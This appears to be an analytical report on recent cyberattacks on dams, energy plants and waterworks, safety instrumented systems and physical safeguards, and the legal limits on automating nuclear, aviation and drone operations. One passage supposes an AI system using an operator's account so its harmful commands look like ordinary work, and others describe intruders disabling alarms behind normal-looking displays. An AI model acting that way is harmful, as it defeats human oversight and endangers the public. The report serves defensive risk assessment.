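On 7 April 2025 somebody remotely opened a valve fully at a small dam on Lake Risevatnet, in western Norway. An extra 497 litres of water a second flowed out for about four hours before anyone noticed, a total of about 7,200 cubic metres, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke.

The riverbed below the dam can carry about 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow was around 2.5% of its capacity. The intruders had complete control of the valve, but it was too small to cause a flood. An assessor can check any dam in the same way, by comparing the maximum flow through its remotely controllable gates with the capacity of the channel below.

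The head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers in August 2025, and the Russian embassy rejected the accusation, but the physical facts aren't in dispute.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and hard frost, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's national computer emergency response team, covers all of these attacks except the one on the smaller heat and power plant.

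The intruders damaged controllers at the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. Grid operators could no longer monitor or command the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska found that the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation too. Even losing all 30 sites at once wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. These substations normally have no staff, so restoring remote control presumably meant sending people to repair or replace the controllers.

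The larger heat plant supplies almost half a million customers. The intruders tried to destroy the data on its computers, but the plant's security software blocked them, and the heat stayed on.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did partly shut down. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the intruders became active in the plant's network at about 5:30 that morning. At around 7:00, a steam turbine and the equipment that treats water for the plant's own processes shut down, and the plant's combined production of heat and electricity stopped. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, while the intruders were still active. The staff were locked out of the affected controllers, so they reset them to factory settings and loaded backup copies of the programs. The intruders' activity in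 the plant ended at around 10:10.

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* puts the start of the recovery about two hours after the attack, which fits if those hours are counted from 5:30. Staff responded within about half an hour of the turbine stopping. CERT Polska calls the outage short without giving its exact length, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response. The heat stored in the network's water would have helped too.

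The intruders had been exploring the plant's network since 18 December before they caused this brief stoppage. They also left at least one controller unable to start, even after a factory reset. CERT Polska found that this controller had not been exposed to the internet, so a scan of the public internet would have missed it.

Some accounts made the attacks sound more serious than they were. A senior minister said in January that they had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, The Record reports. The larger plant's heat supply may well have been at risk if its security software had failed. But according to CERT Polska's analysis, the loss of the wind and solar farms couldn't have caused a national blackout. In August the software distributor Softprom said in *NETSCOUT* (2026) that the other attack had cut heat for 50,000 people. That is wrong, as CERT Polska and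 The Hacker News (2026) both report that supplies continued.

In July 2026, officials formally attributed the attacks disclosed in January to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Record. CERT Polska didn't name a culprit for the attack at the smaller plant.

### American waterworks, July 2026

By the spring of 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and intruders had already disrupted equipment at some American water systems. In April, EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies jointly warned about activity they linked to Iran. On 26 and 27 July, intruders hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, a much larger wave than before.

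The physical effect was clearest in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people. On the Monday morning, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the intruders had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, leaving the town with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible while staff looked for the cause.

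The mayor said staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, Jenna McLaughlin (2026) writes that workers took manual control of the pump and had the water flowing in a couple of hours. The two accounts are compatible. The attacks in the state had begun the day before the operator found the pump off, and neither account establishes how long it had been off by then.

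Braham's water tower gave staff plenty of time. If the tower held an average day's use, the usual standard in Illinois, and was full, a two-hour stoppage would have drained about a twelfth of the water, or less with residents conserving it.

Restoring the plant's remote control took longer. A week after the attack, the plant was still disconnected from the internet, and the city's two public works employees were running it by hand. The mayor explained in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) that nobody could change the treatment without being inside the building. Braham had kept the plant offline as a precaution, but this meant more work for a very small staff.

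In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, the attack took down controllers that track water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms. Crews kept the system running, and communications were working again by Tuesday afternoon. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026) reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept operating manually, and that intruders hit nine systems in Michigan without affecting public health. Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency.

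The Minnesota count of more than 30 covers systems where investigators had confirmed malicious activity. The state's IT agency told Stengle and Tucker that this didn't mean every community had lost service. The count could be that high even if only one town's plant had been shut down, and only for a morning.

On 30 July, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, stated that the activity had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. Minnesota's cities reported no problem with water quality, and by that day none of them was asking residents to change how they used their water. Both accounts can be true because CISA was describing the whole country. McLaughlin reports a brief notice in Clayton County, near Atlanta, after a pumping station failed in the middle of the night. Utilities usually issue a boil-water notice when pressure drops, because dirty groundwater can then seep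 into the pipes, so a notice doesn't mean that anyone has found contamination.

Counts of the states involved vary by date and source. The FBI confirmed at least seven, and the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) still used that figure on 27 August. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gave the higher count by 6 August, citing unnamed sources. CISA later confirmed reports from at least 12 states and more than 100 targeted systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Twelve is the better figure, but it counts states where systems were targeted, and CISA found no significant disruption at any of those systems.

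Even if each of those systems belonged to a different utility, they would make up only about 0.1% of the country's nearly 144,000 public water systems. The Congressional Research Service says that water systems generally aren't connected to one another, so an outage stays within one community, though some of those communities have millions of people.

US intelligence agencies consider Iran the likely culprit but haven't reached a definite conclusion, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. CPO Magazine's *CISA* (2026) still described the attribution as unofficial after CISA published its count. On 25 August, the US Treasury sanctioned Iranian hackers over breaches of critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*). Two days later, the Congressional Research Service's briefing on the July attacks named no culprit.

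### A British generator

A small British power plant also stopped in July 2026, reportedly for four days. The *Irish Times* attributes the four-day figure to the *Sunday Telegraph*, which broke the story and blamed hackers linked to Iran. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but didn't name the plant. It said the wider energy system was never at risk.

According to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), the newspaper's sources said the incident had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. The Irish Times understands that the centre had received no outage reports from regulated power station operators. Both accounts could be right if the plant was too small to count as a regulated power station.

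A four-day interruption would be the longest of the recent cases, but not necessarily the most damaging. The owner may have been replacing ruined equipment, or may have kept a working generator off while engineers checked every computer on the site. Keeping a generator off is easier when the plant isn't essential to anyone.

### Short outages and slow repairs

| Case | Physical effect | How long it lasted | Work by hand | How certain |
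|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, about 2009–10 | Up to about 1,000 centrifuges broken | Months, with output continuing | Replacing machines | Attack certain, number estimated |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Massive damage after a failed furnace shutdown | Unknown | Unknown | One brief official account |
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers without power | Up to 6 hours | Closing breakers at substations | High |
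| Kyiv, 2016 | About 200 megawatts cut off | 75 minutes | Manual switching | High |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | None | Minutes | Correcting a setpoint | Intrusion doubtful |
| Khuzestan Steel, 2022 | Molten metal spilled, fire | Unclear | Unknown | Attackers' footage, damage disputed |
| Lviv, 2024 | Over 600 buildings without heat | Almost 2 days | Correcting the heating controls | Fairly high |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Valve fully open | 4 hours | Noticing and stopping the flow | High |
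| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote control lost, output unaffected | Unclear | Repairing or replacing controllers | High |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Short, with heat uninterrupted | Resetting and reloading controllers | High |
| Braham, 2026 | Well and treatment plant stopped | About 2 hours from discovery | Restoring a backup, running the plant on site | High, culprit unconfirmed |
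| British generator, 2026 | Plant shut down | Reportedly 4 days | Unknown | Incident confirmed, duration from one newspaper |

Six of these cases have a confirmed physical effect and a reasonably definite duration: the two Ukrainian power cuts, Lviv, the Norwegian dam, Braham and the British generator. Their median duration is about five hours. With so few cases, this shows only that hours are more typical than weeks.

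Intruders have also affected far fewer people than some accidents have. The largest outage in the table cut off 225,000 customers, while the Iberian blackout of April 2025, which did not involve an attack, left 55 million people without power. The accidental drop in load in Virginia in July 2026 was about 19 times as large as the drop caused by the 2016 attack near Kyiv, although the data centres in Virginia had backup power.

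Natanz is the only well-established case in this record of lasting damage to heavy machinery, though the two steelworks may be others. US researchers showed that such damage is possible in the 2007 Aurora test, when they wrecked a diesel generator with remote commands. But Triton, malware that reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, is known to have caused only shutdowns. Intruders have more often ruined small electronic devices, such as the controllers at the Polish substations. These cost much less than a turbine, but someone still has to find a replacement, install it and load the right program.

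This helps explain why control often takes longer to restore than service. Ukrainian customers had their power back within six hours in 2015, but some breakers could not be controlled remotely for more than two months. Braham's pump was off for perhaps two hours, but the plant could not be operated remotely for at least a week. An assessor who asks only how long customers were cut off will miss most of the extra labour.

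The outages were short partly because people were there to end them. In Ukraine crews could reach the substations, and in Poland staff were at the plant when the turbine stopped. In Braham an operator came to work on Monday and could run the pump by hand. The same commands sent to a site with nobody nearby could have stopped it until somebody arrived. Software might do some of this recovery, such as reloading a program, if the controllers still accept its commands. In several of these cases they didn't, and someone typically has to go to a controller in person to reset it once it has locked everyone out.

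### Attacks nobody noticed and attacks that never happened

Contractors were doing maintenance at the Polish heat plant on the day of the attack, so the plant's managers assumed that an engineer had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that morning. Without those attacks, the stoppage would probably have been recorded as a contractor's error.

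Restoring a plant after an attack can destroy the evidence. The Polish staff reset the controllers, which got the plant running sooner but erased the records stored there. The intruders wiped other devices. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one old device had kept its log through a reset. An unexplained stoppage at a small waterworks, where two people look after the pumps along with everything else, may never be investigated.

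Owners also have reasons not to disclose intrusions. The German mill is still anonymous after more than a decade, and the British government confirmed its case only after a newspaper reported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that most of the Iranian attacks on the United States since the war began in February 2026 hadn't made headlines.

People also sometimes report intrusions that didn't happen. In November 2011 an official report in Illinois blamed Russian hackers for a burnt-out water pump near Springfield. Investigators found no intrusion. The login from Russia belonged to a contractor who had checked the system at the utility's request while on holiday there. Hackers who want credit, politicians who want money for defences, and companies that sell security can all gain from exaggerating. Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall another case in which so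 many targets were hit at once with an effect on operations. His company sells security, but CISA's count of more than 100 systems in a month makes his statement plausible.

Under-reporting probably makes serious damage look like a larger share of incidents than it is, because brief stoppages are the easiest to overlook. Suppose intruders cause 100 brief stoppages and five cases of serious damage, and the public learns of 10% of the stoppages and 80% of the serious cases. The record would then contain ten stoppages and four serious cases, so serious damage would appear to be 29% of the total when the true share is under 5%. The bias could be weaker for private factories, which can hide a broken furnace more easily than a utility can hide a power cut.

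Outsiders also carried out almost all of the recorded attacks, and they had to explore an unfamiliar plant while risking discovery. An AI system that already had an operator's account wouldn't need to spend 11 days exploring, and its commands would look like ordinary work. The past attacks are therefore better evidence of how equipment responds to bad commands, and of how long people take to fix the problem, than of how often such a system would issue them.

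## Safety systems and mechanical devices that limit commands

Most of the recorded intrusions stopped equipment without breaking it, partly because of staff and partly because of safeguards that limit the damage a control system can cause. Engineers call these safeguards layers of protection. Most were designed for broken parts and human error, and some withstand hostile commands much better than others. An assessor therefore needs to know both which actuators software can command and what would happen if software gave the worst possible command.

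### From a wrong setpoint to a burst vessel

Suppose a compressor feeds gas into a steel vessel at a chemical plant. The vessel normally operates at 10 bar and can safely hold 16. Somebody enters a setpoint of 30 bar.

A controller may reject a pressure setting that exceeds a limit in its program, say 11 bar. A similar limit would have blocked the lye setpoint of 11,100 parts per million at Oldsmar, whoever entered it. *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)*, from WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for water utilities, recommends checking that inputs are plausible. Such checks cost little and catch typing errors, but anyone who can change the program can remove them.

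If the pressure rises anyway, an alarm sounds at 12 bar. The alarm doesn't lower the pressure, so it helps only if somebody notices it and has time to act. An AI system could respond faster than an operator, but if it sent the bad command, the alarm has to reach somebody else.

At 14 bar, the safety instrumented system takes over. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring a process to a safe state. Here, a second pressure sensor sends its readings to a dedicated controller, which closes a valve on the feed line. Such a valve usually needs a steady signal to stay open, just as the Emma Well's pump needs one to keep running, so a power failure also closes it. The system covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and a person often has to reset it after it acts.

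A spring holds a relief valve shut until the gas reaches 16 bar. The gas then pushes the valve open and escapes through a pipe, often to a flare. The valve contains no software and has no connection through which anyone could send it a command to stay closed.

A relief valve stops the vessel from bursting, but it doesn't keep the plant running, and the escaping gas may be toxic. The valve also has to be the right size. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation* (2025) compares the flow through a failed pressure regulator with the flow the relief device can release. If more gas comes in than the valve can release, the pressure can keep rising even with the valve wide open. A valve with far too much capacity may chatter, opening and closing rapidly until it fails.

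Other devices protect against other hazards:

| Device | What triggers it | What it limits | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture disc | Pressure bursts a thin sheet, usually of metal | Pressure in a vessel or pipe | Loss of the contents, and a stoppage while someone fits a new disc |
| Mechanical overspeed trip | A spring-held bolt in the shaft flies outward | Speed of a turbine | Damage at normal speed, such as from a lack of oil |
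| Hardwired interlock | A switch breaks the circuit that powers a motor | One particular movement, such as starting with a guard open | Anything outside that circuit |
| Protective relay | Abnormal current, voltage or frequency | Damage from electrical faults | The power cut when the breaker opens |

The overspeed trip detects when a turbine is spinning too fast and stops it without electronics. A spring holds back a bolt that spins with the turbine. The outward force on the bolt grows with the square of the turbine's speed, so at 10% above normal speed it is 21% higher (1.1² = 1.21). Engineers adjust the spring to give way at about that point, and the bolt then strikes a lever that shuts off the steam. Protective relays were once mechanical too, but most new ones are small computers with settings that software can change.

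Operators may find it hard to tell a hardwired interlock from one that exists only in software. *An Old Guys Perspective of Cyber* (Rohde, 2024) describes tests of electric car chargers at Idaho National Laboratory. A charger should put voltage on its plug only after confirming that a car is connected, but the researchers got 826 volts on an unconnected plug. Commands alone could not have done this if plugging in a car had physically completed the circuit that closes the charger's power switch. In another test, the researchers made the screen show an impossible 21.5 megawatts, which had no physical effect.

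### How often a safety function fails

IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the main standard for safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants. The first edition, IEC (2003), defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the average probability that a safety function fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by that probability.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
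|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A SIL 1 function fails dangerously at most once in ten demands and a SIL 2 function at most once in a hundred, as the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs explains. These limits apply to functions that rarely have to act. For functions in continuous use, the standard sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour.

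The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, so an excellent controller can't make up for a valve that sticks. According to IEC, a single SIL 4 function is rare in the process industry, and a company whose analysis calls for one should consider making the process itself safer. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016) offers methods for choosing a level but doesn't prescribe one for any particular application.

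The probability of failure depends partly on how often people test the equipment. A valve that stays open for months may have seized without anyone knowing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of *λ* a year and staff test the valve every *T* years, a fault has on average existed for half the interval when they find it, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly

*λT* / 2.

A valve that seizes on average once in 100 years and is tested every year has a 0.005 probability of failing when needed, which is in the SIL 2 range. If the tests slip to every four years, the probability rises to 0.02 and the function drops to SIL 1. A plant that ran for years without people would gradually lose its protection in this way, unless software could do the tests.

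### Multiplying the layers

Engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an upset would get past every safeguard. They multiply the frequency of the upset by the probability that each safeguard fails.

For the gas vessel, suppose the control system drives the pressure too high once in ten years. This is close to the best that the standard lets engineers assume. IEC doesn't allow them to claim fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, and a year has 8,760 hours, so that comes to about one failure in 11 years. Suppose also that the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, that the safety instrumented system has the 0.005 probability worked out above, and that the relief valve sticks one time in 100. The vessel then bursts

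0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000005 times a year,

or once in two million years.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Otherwise, the calculation must use the safety system's probability of failing given that the alarm has already failed. If the two are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 of upsets. But if there is a 5% chance that one cause disables both, perhaps because they share a network or an engineer's laptop, the probability becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0005, or about 0.05, which is roughly 100 times as high. Upgrading the safety system to SIL 3 would hardly change this, because nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

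Someone with enough access could deliberately enter the bad setpoint, silence the alarm and disable the safety function, which would raise the last two probabilities close to 1. The frequency of one upset in ten years comes from records of equipment failures, so it is of little use for attacks. It is more useful to estimate how often an attack would burst the vessel, which is about one time in 100 with the relief valve and nearly every time without it.

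The relief valve remains useful during an attack on the software because the attack doesn't affect it. The valve may be stuck, but the attack doesn't make that more likely. Mechanical and electronic devices can still share other causes of failure. For example, IEC asks designers to check whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors.

The standard partly addresses shared causes. It limits the risk reduction factor engineers can claim for an ordinary control system to less than 10, however good the system looks. It also says that access to the ordinary control program shouldn't let anyone cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. But analysts have mostly used these methods for accidents. INL's report *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* covers layers-of-protection analysis among other techniques, and its abstract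 says traditional methods often fall short on cyber threats.

Even a perfect relief valve limits only pressure. A command can ruin a batch of product, overflow a tank or overdose drinking water without bringing the pressure near the valve's limit. An assessor therefore has to identify, for each hazard, which layer of protection would still work if all the software were hostile, and some hazards will have none.

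### What happened to the layers in practice

The 2007 Aurora test showed that installed protection may not cover the relevant hazard at all. In the test, INL wrecked a 27-ton generator with commands. Waltman's *Aurora* reports that the test lasted three minutes, after almost a year of planning, and that the project cost over two million dollars. According to Power Magazine, specialists in protective relays planned the test to reflect real conditions, with none of the protective equipment disabled.

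The remedy was another piece of hardware, a device that isolates rotating machines. Perry Pederson, who had led the government programme behind the test, writes in Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that the device went from idea to commercial product within months. It is unclear how many owners have installed such protection. One commentator, in Control Global's *18 years later*, still calls Aurora an existential threat to infrastructure and warns of long waits for repairs and replacement equipment. Anyone responsible for a large generator or motor can easily ask whether it has this protection.

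The 2017 Triton intrusion at a Saudi refinery targeted a different layer, the safety instrumented system. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the intruders meant to make the refinery run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. Instead, their software caused a fault, and the safety system automatically shut the refinery down twice. The suspects then tried unsuccessfully to hack a US company that owned similar refineries.

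The shutdowns are good evidence for designing safety systems to stop the process when something inside them goes wrong. They are much weaker evidence that the systems can withstand intruders, because a mistake in the attackers' software saved the plant. If the software had worked, only the mechanical devices and the staff would have been left to protect it. The episode also shows that safety systems can make a plant easier to stop, since an attacker who only wanted to halt production could have done so by triggering a shutdown.

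In 2026, intruders gained access to the protective functions of many smaller facilities. A US government advisory, FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), was updated with new findings on 22 July, days before the attacks on Minnesota's waterworks. It reports that changes to the controllers' programs had disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so systems could become unsafe without any warning to operators. At one site, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

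Kurt Gaudette of Dragos says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) that "operators see normal displays" and no alerts sound. An operator at Oldsmar caught a bad setpoint on the screen, but operators might not catch an attack that leaves their displays looking normal.

The advisory names ordinary PLCs rather than dedicated safety controllers. Small facilities often have no separate safety instrumented system, so the control program, its limits and its alarms may all be in one device. An analyst assessing accident risk might count those as three layers of protection, but an intruder who can reprogram the device can change all three. If the rule that stops a well pump when the water gets low exists only in the PLC, anyone who can rewrite the program can delete that rule. A float switch wired into the motor starter's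 circuit would still stop the pump.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published by Palo Alto Networks' research arm on 30 November, traces how one group moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The group, which US agencies link to Iran, targeted internet-exposed equipment at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 cites CISA for the finding about safety logic. The two publications therefore shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation, although Unit 42 did its own research on the group's servers.

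The advisory recommends turning the physical switch on each Rockwell controller to "run", which generally blocks changes to the program over the network, though operators can still change setpoints. Somebody then has to go to the controller and turn the switch before a genuine update, and this human step is intentional.

### Are safety layers becoming more networked?

Safety systems are probably becoming more networked, though no count of networked ones seems to exist. Owners connect them so that engineers can see from their desks why a system shut the plant down, and because control and safety equipment that share software tools and spare parts are cheaper to buy and maintain. In 2003, the IEC already allowed control and safety systems to exchange operating information, provided that this didn't compromise safety. Some turbines now have electronic overspeed protection instead of a bolt and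 spring. The electronic version is easier to test and can be more accurate, but it runs on software.

Evidence about industrial equipment in general suggests the same trend. Rohde recalls that in 2004 the usual advice was to isolate control systems from everything, but by 2024 researchers were modifying the built-in software of motor drives, building controls and medical devices. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* says owners can rely less and less on the assumption that such equipment is physically separate from other networks. The company sells network security, so it has an interest in this claim, but Triton showed intruders could reach at least one safety system.

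A one-way link, whose hardware can send data but not receive it, lets a control room monitor a safety system without being able to change it. An assessor should ask where each layer's program is, who can alter it and from where. In an INL method published in 2025, engineers make a similar inventory of a system's mechanical, electrical, programmable and network components.

### Adding physical limits where the consequences are worst

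In INL's approach, called cyber-informed engineering, engineers first identify the worst things a control system could do, then change the physical design so that it can't do them, or can do much less harm. INL's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)* distinguishes these engineered controls from ordinary cybersecurity, which protects the digital equipment. INL's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* says the approach complements existing security standards.

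A small waterworks could limit its chlorine dose this way. Suppose the normal dose is 1 milligram per litre and the US limit, an annual average, is 4. The utility could buy a feed pump that delivers only 3 milligrams per litre at full speed. No setpoint or altered program could then push the dose above 3 while water flowed normally. An electrician could also wire the feed pump's power supply through the well pump's starter, so that the feed pump runs only when the well pump does and can't inject chlorine into still water.

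The small pump does not protect against a command to stop dosing. It also leaves less room for legitimate changes, such as speeding up the pump as the stored chlorine weakens. If the utility wanted more than 3 milligrams per litre after a contamination scare, somebody would have to fit a bigger pump.

INL describes the approach as cost-effective, but the cost varies greatly with the equipment and when the change is made. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* (2022) compares the approach to rustproofing, which is better done in the factory than added later. Choosing a smaller pump for a new waterworks may cost nothing extra, while adding a relief system to a working refinery could require a shutdown.

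The purchase price may not be the largest cost. Suppose an extra trip device costs $50,000 and stops the plant by mistake once in ten years, at $500,000 a time. The mistaken shutdowns cost an average of $50,000 a year, so each year the owner expects to lose as much as the device cost to buy. This is a strong reason to add physical limits only where the possible damage is very large. Idaho National Laboratory follows this principle in a related programme, offering its most intensive help to organisations whose services are critical to national security (*Tier 1 Engagement Expectations*, 2021).

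*Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (ODNI, 2024) sets out simpler advice for smaller utilities from US agencies and WaterISAC, including installing independent safety systems. Even a simple float switch needs someone to check that it still moves, and relief valves typically go to a workshop for testing every few years. These checks belong on the assessor's list of human steps, although at most plants other jobs will be due much sooner.

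## Where people and analog controls are kept in charge

People still do some steps because no machine can yet do them. Where software could do a step but doesn't, an assessor should find out why, since the reason affects how long that is likely to last. The law may require a person, a designer may have deliberately left the step to a person or to equipment without software, or the owner may never have paid to replace an old control.

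A legal requirement to keep a person or an analog control in charge can disappear at every site at once when regulators change the rule. A designer's choice to do so usually lasts as long as the equipment, especially if it is built into the wiring or pipework. Controls that remain only because there is no money to replace them are the least likely to last, since the next upgrade may remove them without anyone asking whether they were useful. Until 2019, for instance, a US system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology. Intruders couldn't reach the disks over the internet, but that was mostly a side effect of their age, and the air force replaced them with modern storage.

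### Licensed operators at nuclear plants

US law sets a minimum crew for nuclear power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced the current rule in July 1983, in response to the Three Mile Island accident four years earlier. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two other operators on every shift. Staffing each post around the clock takes about 4.2 people, so the plant needs 17 licensed operators, before allowing for training and holidays.

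Falling below the minimum control-room staffing counts as a lapse even when it is brief. NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes four minutes in November 1994 when this happened at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina. Two operators had left the control room, leaving a senior operator and three unlicensed trainees. One trainee realised that no licensed operator was supervising him directly, and the senior operator paged a colleague to come back.

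Owners can apply for exemptions, and the NRC's guidance on judging their requests says it expects advanced automation to change the size and roles of crews. Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules that makes smaller crews easier to justify, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that an applicant can now base the number of operators on an analysis of its own plant, without an exemption.

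Part 53 is most flexible for plants that can meet the safety criteria for accidents without human action. According to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk Informed Technology Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. The rule itself, in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, still requires enough operators to monitor the reactors continuously. They must be able to shut a reactor down immediately "from their location" and send maintenance staff promptly. This seems to allow an operator to work from another town, but the owner's staffing plan must also cover maintenance, security and firefighting.

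Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, so an owner couldn't simply give an AI system an operator's account. But automation that the NRC approves as part of the plant can do a lot without using an operator's controls. Part 53 permits load following, in which a reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, and K&L Gates notes that the older rules don't. An automated system can be the only safeguard under Part 53 that is able to refuse an unsafe request. Software could therefore request a change in output and other software could accept it, without a person approving either step.

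A licensed operator must also approve any emergency action that departs from the plant's licence, and must directly supervise most movements of fuel in the core.

NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, rules for microreactors and other low-risk designs, would allow off-site or fully autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. Under the 1983 staffing minimum, ten single-reactor plants need about 170 licensed people, while staffing one post around the clock to oversee ten microreactors would take about four. But if each microreactor produced 5 megawatts, the fleet would still need about five times as many operators per megawatt as a conventional 1,000-megawatt plant. That gap helps explain why developers of very small reactors need the staffing rules to change.

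Part 57 was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change to become final under the presidential order that Part 57 would help carry out. The reforms may also reach existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The legal minimum has lasted more than 40 years but could change considerably within the next few.

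### Replacing analog protection at Limerick

Many nuclear plants also have protection systems with no software. In an analog circuit, a voltage represents a measurement such as pressure, and electronics compare it with a fixed reference voltage that represents the limit. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the circuit triggers a shutdown. To change the limit, someone generally has to go to a cabinet and adjust a component.

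In January 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Limerick nuclear plant, near Philadelphia, replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating US plant allowed to make such a large digital retrofit, and much of the country's nuclear fleet still relies on analog controls.

Owners seem to have kept the old systems mainly because replacing them was expensive and risky. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributes the industry's reluctance to the perceived regulatory and financial risks of going first. The Limerick project will cost $167 million, according to the plant's owner, Constellation (2026). The two reactors produce up to 2,317 megawatts, so at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that equals about 60 days of sales. If a problem with the new system kept one reactor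 off for an extra month, the owner would also lose about $42 million in sales.

Constellation plans to install the equipment in phases while the reactors are shut down for refuelling. Its *Supplement to License Amendment Request* (2024) set a target of starting with Unit 1 in 2026. The NRC expects its approval to make similar upgrades easier elsewhere. If this first upgrade goes well, other plants will have much less reason to keep analog protection.

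If several safety systems share one digital platform, a single software fault could affect all of them. The upgrade described in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) therefore includes a separate "diverse" protection system, which runs on the plant's ordinary control platform. The same fault is unlikely to appear in both platforms, but the separation protects less well against an intruder who can change both. The project also adds automated aids that will do some of the work of operating the safety systems.

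### Crews on aircraft, trains and ships

US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, although an autopilot usually flies most of the route. Manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 a study for the European Union's aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Small aircraft need only one pilot, and some have a system that can land them automatically if the pilot falls ill. The two-pilot rule therefore has more to do with handling failures of equipment or people than with whether software can land a plane.

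US rules for small commercial drones normally require the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight, so operators need special permission to fly farther. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for these longer flights. Staff would mostly supervise automated flights instead of steering each drone. An assessor should check which rules apply to a given operator, since the proposal would remove a person from many flights without any change in the drones.

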